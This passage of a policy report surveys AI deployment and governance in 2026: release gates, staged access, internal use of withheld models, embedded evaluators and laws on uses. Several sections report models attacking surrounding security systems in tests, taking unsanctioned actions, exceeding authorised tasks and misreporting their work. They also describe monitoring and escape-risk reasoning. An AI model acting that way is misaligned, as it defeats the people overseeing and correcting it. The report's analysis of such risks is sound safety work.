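| Paid interface with safeguards | The developer, through accounts and automatic filters | The developer, which can refuse requests or close accounts | Yes, but businesses may depend on it |
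| General release | The developer, though it may know little about free users | The developer, though banned users can open new accounts | Yes, but millions of people may depend on it |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | No |

Developers often combine these options. *Staged release* means giving access in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a fast staged release. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow "in the coming days", and restricted the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. A step that lasts only a few days can reveal common faults but not those that take longer to appear.

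A developer can also release one model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable, which anyone can use, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another Claude model. Mythos relaxes those limits for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

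A developer that hosts a model can withdraw access to it. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable to its customers for a time in 2026, then restored it for some US organisations after the US government approved, according to notices on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in 2025, saying "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Samaa TV reported. The developer can delete the download page or publish a safer version, but existing copies will keep working, even on computers with no internet connection, and their owners can train the safeguards away. This also protects honest users, because an agency that runs its own copy doesn't lose it when a supplier or a foreign government decides to cut off access.

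### How a release gate works

A *release gate* is a set of conditions that a model must meet before its developer gives more people access. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies that set such conditions, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a release gate in use.

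Access decisions start with a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

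OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested the model. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public only recently, and had experts try the model against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found flaws there that nobody had reported, and OpenAI classed the model as Critical.

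The safeguards had to cover both criminals using the model and the model acting without permission. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters check the requests the model doesn't refuse. In another test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it can't show that Astra never would, because a model that tried it 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without an attempt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers it an open question whether training a model to behave this way is reliable, which is a reason for having several layers of safeguards.

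OpenAI's leaders make the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

Monitoring continues after release. Automatic checks examine the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a business runs through its own software stops. OpenAI warns that the checks will interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

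The obvious weakness is that one company sets the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether to release the model, and it earns money only if it does. The thresholds are also mainly for sudden, severe harms such as cyberattacks. Astra's gate would not have caught a tutor that leaves pupils unable to work alone, or a chatbot that helps people overwhelm an agency with letters, because those harms appear only after months of wide use.

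### Three decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to sell it to the public. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, its first for a model that was not on sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic offered $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud service also offered the model, but only to organisations on an approved list, with priority for companies and volunteer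 projects whose software hundreds of millions of people rely on.

Better alignment could not easily have replaced this restriction. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief, so even a well-aligned model cannot help only the owner unless it knows who is asking. Vetting customers provides that information, but it also leaves out small organisations that nobody thought to invite, although Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

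Vetting customers does not control what a model does on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most were by Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September over alignment concerns. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the task the user had authorised and whether it reported honestly what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

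This is good evidence that a release gate can stop a finished product, even one scheduled for launch. However, finding that the new model is worse than the previous one doesn't show that the previous one was good enough.

Anthropic announced a broader restriction on November 30. It has paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve, as chief executive Dario Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic delayed training its next model. The stated problem is a safeguard around the models, so the pause could end without any change to how the models behave. Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters are good enough, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it has ended the pause because the filters work or because a rival has released something better.

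### How long a developer can hold back

A developer that withholds its own model cannot stop others from releasing a similar one. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks, according to AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

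These figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can already use. If a company withholds a model four months ahead of its public one, an open model three months behind the public one is seven months behind the withheld one. Withholding a model might also lengthen the gap, because other developers can't train their models on its answers until it is released. Even so, a company that withholds a dangerous ability for two years should expect others to offer it long before the two years are up, with safeguards anyone can remove. Governments can restrict who buys such models, but criminals are unlikely to comply.

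A delay of a few months can help a lot if people use the time to prevent harm, but it only postpones harms that nobody is working to prevent. If a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fixed 30% of the remaining flaws each month, 343 would be left after three months and 82 after seven. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window".

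Developers of closed models also face pressure from each other. In August OpenAI paused some work on safety grounds, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might end up on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public. A company that waits alone may lose customers to a competitor with weaker access restrictions, and its caution would then protect fewer people than it appears to.

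### Why withholding a model moves risk inside the company

A company that decides not to release a model may still use it internally to write software and do research. Withholding the model removes the risk that comes with millions of customers, but a failure inside the company can do unusual damage because staff may give the model access to the company's code, its computers and the training of the next model.

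The harm formula from earlier can be used to compare public and internal use. If ChatGPT has 12 billion conversations a week and a company's internal agents do 10 million tasks in the same week, there is 1,200 times as much public use. At the same failure rate, internal use would be as risky overall if its average failure did 1,200 times as much harm. That is plausible for a model that could sabotage its successor's training, but not for one that only summarises meetings.

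*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues from the evaluator Apollo Research, describes two ways that internal deployment could go badly wrong. An AI system that secretly pursued its own goals could use its role in research to gain resources or pass those goals on to later models. And if AI sped up a company's research enough, the company could gain great power before governments or the public noticed. The report points out that laboratories working with dangerous pathogens must follow safety rules even if they never sell a product. It recommends that AI companies extend their safety policies to internal use and tell governments more about that use.

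The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal test, and OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

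The accounts came from insiders, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But OpenAI has changed its rules in a way that is consistent with those accounts. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should write structured safety documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning. Anthropic is trying a simpler measure and will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

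The law only lightly regulates how developers use their own models internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months. The act does not require them to get permission before using a model internally.

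The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the market. Its introductory text exempts some purely internal uses but also says that the most powerful models should always meet the relevant duties, so it is unclear how far the act covers a model that no customer uses. The accompanying code of practice asks companies to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets both sets of rules, says that risk assessment "may take place" during development, which is weaker than a promise that it will.

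### When any use is dangerous

If internal use can be as dangerous as release, choosing the right users may not help much with the strongest systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and whatever they meant to do with it. On this view, limiting access to approved customers would not prevent the harm, because the system would be dangerous as soon as anyone ran it.

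A simple formula shows what the argument depends on:

expected escapes = number of tasks × chance that the model tries × chance that the safeguards fail

Better alignment reduces the second factor, while isolation and monitoring reduce the third. A company might run 10 million internal tasks a year with a model that tries to escape once in 100,000 tasks, or 100 times a year. If the safeguards stop 99% of these attempts, one succeeds each year, which is still far too many if a single escape would be a catastrophe. If the model is capable enough to defeat the safeguards every time, all 100 succeed, and the company could get back to one a year only by making the model a hundred times less likely to try.

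Alignment therefore matters most where models can reliably defeat the safeguards meant to contain them. Nobody knows how close current models are to that point. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues argued in *AI Control* (2023) that developers can make good use of models they don't trust, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check a stronger one's work and send the most suspicious parts to people. This works only while the weaker model can recognise problems in the work. OpenAI relies on similar monitoring for Astra, but accepts that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable.

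The argument is sound for systems that can defeat every safeguard, but it is a weaker objection to using deployment decisions to reduce risk than it seems. Whether to run such a system at all is still a deployment decision, and the only one that works without alignment. Even if alignment were solved, it would matter a great deal who could give the system orders, because a perfectly obedient system of that power would be extremely dangerous in the hands of a would-be dictator.

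### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't easily check how a company controls its own staff's access to the models it is developing. *Embedded evaluators* are independent researchers who work inside an AI company, with access to unpublished material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access". The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help criminals or competitors.

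Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's six researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

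OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but the four agreements OpenAI announced in November each cover particular questions. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, including during internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

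The rules on talking to employees are the most contentious. If staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages and that employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo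 was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Even generous access may not make an outside evaluator an effective check on a developer. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners in large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which was written before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same building as METR. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

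Gyges is right about authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. Publishing still has some value, particularly when a model is used internally and no customer will report a fault. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, so readers should be able to tell whether an evaluation found no problems or was incomplete. These arrangements are best understood as a way to find problems, and someone else needs the power to act on them.

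### Letting governments block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until they have passed technical tests. He proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release.

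This would stop a company from overruling its own advisers and releasing the model anyway, which is the main weakness of a voluntary gate. It would also assure a cautious company that rivals in the same country had to meet the same standard.

How well regulators could block dangerous models would depend on the accuracy of their tests. If they examined 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, and their tests caught 90% of dangerous models but also failed 10% of safe ones, they would block about 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year. About two in three blocks would be mistakes. That may be acceptable if a mistake costs a company three months of sales and a missed danger could kill thousands of people. It would not be worthwhile if the danger were modest or an equally capable open model were already available abroad.

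A government could also abuse the power, for example by delaying a company that had criticised it. Amodei would therefore limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those limits seem wise, but they mean officials could not block a model for making pupils dependent on it or overloading the courts. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a new competitor. That is a reason to examine the details closely, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

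The proposal works best for models that run on their developers' computers. A government could order a company to switch off a hosted model, but it could not undo the release of downloadable weights, so those models need testing before release. The power to block also applies only to release. Unless lawmakers extended it to internal use, a company whose model had failed the tests could keep using it for its own research.

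## Laws and rules on where AI may be used

Blocking a model's release also prevents its useful applications. A government can instead leave the model on sale and restrict particular uses, or decide who may use it and who pays when it causes harm. Such rules can address the slow harms that release tests miss, because legislators can write a rule for schools or courts without knowing which model those institutions will use. But a rule on use works only if someone can detect the use and stop it.

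### A ban on one use

*Nudification* apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The European Union has banned them since December 2, 2026. Lawmakers agreed on the ban in May, after worldwide outrage earlier that year over sexualised images made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

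The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic AI-generated images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to make such material, or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. A person who deliberately uses any AI system to make it also breaks the ban. Developers may still build models that are technically able to produce such material.

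For general systems like Grok, the ban works partly through alignment, because it sets a standard that developers' models and filters must meet. Alignment can't help with an app built to digitally undress people, because the app already does what its maker intends. Authorities have to shut such an app down or cut it off from its customers.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most only asked users to tick a box confirming that they had consent. Mantzarlis and a colleague also uploaded a lifelike picture of an invented person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free. This doesn't prove that the sites broke the law,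 since the ban protects only real, identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests letting investigators test the sites with real photographs that volunteers donate.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and some were not ready. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. Austria had not yet named an authority, according to a press release from the country's Green party, Grüne (2026).

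Results from the first day are weak evidence of the ban's eventual effect, but some sites will probably evade it. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, but these are unlikely to deter an operator nobody can find. Only about a sixth of the sites' visits came from the EU, so a site could lose all its users there and stay in business. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can set up another site with a model like that.

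Nudification sites depend on larger companies that authorities can reach. Mantzarlis found that they relied on services from firms such as Google and Cloudflare. In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission says it has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) go further in *Targeted and Ignored*, proposing that app stores, payment companies and web hosts be legally required to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Eight women had fake images online at the time. Many of the others appeared on pages that put their portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. A fall in European visits to these sites would be a better measure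 of success than the number of sites taken down, because a new site can replace an old one within days.

### Duties for high-risk uses

The AI Act allows other risky uses under certain conditions. Those it classes as high-risk include hiring, education, essential services, policing, justice and border control, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies that supply AI for these purposes must assess its risks, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it.

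These duties, which took years to write, were due to begin in August 2026, but the same amendment that banned nudification postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028. The European Union says it postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. It also wanted to make European companies more competitive, and lawmakers reached a deal five months after the proposal, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

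A 16-month delay matters if use is growing quickly. If the number of employers with an AI hiring filter doubled every eight months, it would quadruple during the delay. A grace period adds to the problem. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring filter before the deadline can keep selling copies afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This rewards companies for selling a product early and then avoiding significant changes to it. The loophole may be small for products built on language models, because suppliers replace the models often, but that depends on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

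The amendment also weakened the rule that companies must ensure staff who work with AI understand it. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. This affects dependence on AI because human oversight is worth little if the overseer can't tell when the system is wrong.

Since August 2, 2026, other parts of the act have required chatbots to tell users that they are not human and deepfakes to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These rules should help people who might mistake a machine for a person, but they don't protect someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and believes its flattery.

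Nobody can yet measure the effect of the legal duties for high-risk AI uses. In principle, they suit the filter the agency uses to rank eviction appeals, provided regulators classify that ranking as high-risk. They don't cover the chatbots tenants use to write the appeals, so the agency would still receive too many letters even with perfect compliance.

### Permission in stages

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from particular state laws. In one pilot, adults can get their first prescription for an acne cream or gel from an AI system made by Nolla Health, without visiting a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, which covers the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself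 and a doctor reviews them daily. In the third, doctors review a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

Stages of this size reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 20, doctors would almost certainly see one among the first 100 patients. If it made one with one patient in 1,000, they would have only a 45% chance of seeing any among the first 600. Stages of this size are probably enough for acne creams but would not be enough for drugs that can kill.

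In an older Utah pilot, an AI system made by the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for 191 common drugs. In its first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The 97% figure is a lenient measure because it includes cases that only one of the two doctors approved. The sample was also small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and their agreement with the AI doesn't show that patients did well. Utah has started an independent review.

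The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would help patients who need their medicine, but the earlier results would then be from a different version of the system, so the pilot should return to an earlier stage after a large adjustment.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and wrote that it had learned of the pilot only after it had started. News From The States reported that the state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, but that it can change or cancel the pilot if the AI misses safety benchmarks.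 No serious incidents had come to light, though outside testers found possible weaknesses that a malicious user could exploit. Slides from the State of Utah list changes to the pilot, including outside checks of the company's data and the removal of one drug.

A company can't easily get around the need for state permission, because pharmacies hand over prescription drugs only to people with a valid prescription. A chatbot that only gives medical advice faces no such barrier. The permission is also easy to withdraw. It expires after a year, so officials can end it without proving harm. They can also withdraw part of a permission, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. But a state can waive only its own laws, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

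### Limits for schools and children

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils, Education Week (September 2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

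A district can ban chatbots in schools within weeks and lift the ban just as fast. The ban affects how much pupils depend on AI. It would have stopped the unguided practice that harmed the Turkish pupils, but also the guided lessons that helped pupils in Sierra Leone. Because pupils can still use chatbots at home, a school ban could remove supervised use, which has better evidence behind it, without stopping unsupervised use.

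Neither city has results yet. Los Angeles could produce some by lifting its moratorium in randomly chosen schools first, then later giving pupils in every school the same test to take without AI. Setting work in class rather than as homework would probably do more to make pupils think for themselves than a ban that applies only at school.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots themselves rather than the places where they are used. When an operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must by default suggest a break at least every three hours. A child can avoid this by giving a false age. Three hours is also a very long conversation, and nobody has shown that such reminders make children less dependent on chatbots.

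### Lawsuits, insurance and incident reports

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

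*Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm, lets a company decide how to prevent that harm. Suppose a safeguard would cost £10 million a year and prevent 1,000 injuries, each worth £50,000 in damages. If every victim could win in court, the safeguard would save the company £50 million, so the company would pay for it. If only one victim in ten could prove that the company's chatbot caused the injury, the safeguard would save £5 million, and the company would make more money by letting the injuries happen. Proof is especially hard when harm builds up slowly, as with a pupil who never learns to work alone. An attorney general can partly correct this problem by suing on behalf of many people at once.

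Courts take years to decide, and these cases have not established that OpenAI is responsible. A company may also use its terms of service to limit its liability. For Utah's acne pilot, however, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from its AI's output.

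Insurance makes a company pay now for the risk of a later lawsuit. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system, according to Medical Economics (2026). An insurer can charge less to customers with better safeguards, and it can change its terms every year. Correlated failures make AI harder to insure. In the earlier example of 10,000 organisations, claims of £100,000 per failure would average £1 million a week, but in a week when 500 organisations failed together the insurer would owe £50 million. It would have to hold that money in reserve and charge for doing so, or refuse to cover AI. But if it charged less to customers who kept a second supplier, insurance would reward diversity, which none of the other measures does.

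Incident reporting is meant to help people notice faults sooner. California's law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The AI Act has a similar duty for high-risk systems, though it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules define those systems. Companies can report only what they find, and OpenAI took about two months to detect what its agents had begun doing before the Hugging Face break-in. These laws also don't cover slow harms, such as an AI tutor making its pupils lazy.

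### What governments buy

A government can set conditions for its own purchases without regulating anyone else. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using such models, which are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

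The warning applies Collingridge's dilemma to suppliers and is a good reason to decide early. But the proposed remedy might increase another risk. If companies replaced Chinese models with the few leading American ones, more of them would fail together, and they would give up models that no supplier can switch off. The chairs propose building up American open models, but by Sebastian Raschka's comparison, the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

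Procurement rules can reduce dependence more directly if they make it easier for the buyer to stop using a system. The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in to one vendor. An agency could also require a supplier to hand over its records in a usable form, and could test once a year whether staff can work without the system. Such terms start with the next contract and last only as long as it does. They don't cover private companies' own purchases, though a supplier that has built a way for the government to leave can offer it to other customers.

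### Votes on data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

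These votes restrict the machines that AI runs on, not how people use it. They can stop a local project at once, but the developer can build in another town, and residents who voted no can still use ChatGPT. Even a lasting national effect would slow the industry only modestly. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, a permanent 5% cut in the computing power sold each quarter would set the industry back by about three weeks.

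The votes may matter more for human influence, because AI companies still need land, water, electricity and permits, which give local residents bargaining power. A town could ask for lower bills or a share of the revenue instead of refusing outright, but that power is limited if a poorer town nearby will accept less.

### Taxes on automation

Tax law can make it cheaper to replace a worker with a machine than to keep the worker, even when the machine costs more before tax. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at only about 5% after its 2017 tax reform. Suppose a worker costs £30,000 a year before tax and an AI system that does the same job costs £35,000. At tax rates of 25% and 5%, the employer pays £37,500 for the worker and £36,750 for the AI, so it chooses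 the AI even though the AI uses more resources.

South Korea came close to taxing automation in 2017, when its government moved to reduce companies' tax deductions for investing in it. In October 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies. Such a tax is hard to define, because the same software may replace one worker and help another. Companies could also move the work to a country without the tax.

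Even a tax on AI that nobody could avoid might not protect human influence. A government funded by AI revenue would depend less on its citizens' work, a problem oil states already have. Lower taxes on labour would protect that influence better, because they keep more people in jobs that somebody needs done. But the government would have to replace the lost revenue, and as wages shrink, AI companies are the obvious source.

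### Matching levers to mechanisms

| Lever | Time to take effect | Main way around it | How to reverse it | What it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Under a year in the EU, longer to enforce | Offshore sites and open-weight models | New law | Failures at scale, where general models lack safeguards |
| Duties on high-risk uses | Years | Selling an unchanged older design | New law, as with the EU's delay | Failures at scale, and some dependence |
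| Permission in stages | Months | Difficult where users need a licensed product | Expires by itself | Failures at scale and dependence |
| School limits | Weeks | Chatbots at home | District decision | Dependence |
| Liability | Years | Harms that victims can't prove | New law or a higher court | Failures at scale |
| Insurance | Months | Going without cover | Yearly renewal | Failures at scale, especially correlated ones |
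| Incident reporting | Days or weeks after an incident | Not looking for faults | New law | Failures at scale |
| Procurement rules | Next contract | Private buyers | Next contract | Dependence on one supplier |
| Data-centre votes | At once, in one town | Building elsewhere | Another vote | Lost human influence, slightly |
| Automation taxes | Years | Relabelling software or moving abroad | New law | Lost human influence, if people keep their jobs |

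Most of these rules address failures at scale, which better alignment would also reduce. None of them does much to help institutions overloaded with AI-written letters. People are entitled to send honest letters, and a law against using AI to write them would be unfair to people who write badly and almost impossible to enforce. An overloaded agency has to change its own forms and procedures.

There is little evidence about any of these rules. Utah's renewal pilot has produced five months of data, and most of the other rules are too new to evaluate or are still proposals. Staged permission has the best chance of producing better evidence, because deployments must collect results to continue.

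### A government that wants faster adoption

China's government is trying to speed up the use of AI. In August 2025 its State Council, the country's cabinet, published its *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI Plus" Initiative*, which set adoption targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government's reasons are mainly economic. It expects AI to raise productivity, create new industries and improve public services. China's working-age population is also shrinking, so machines that replace workers may ease a labor shortage instead of causing unemployment.

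The initiative also tells officials to assess the risk to jobs and to favour uses that create work. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed that chatbots with human-like personalities remind users to take a break after two hours, an hour sooner than California requires for children. A government can promote AI in general while restricting the uses it considers harmful.

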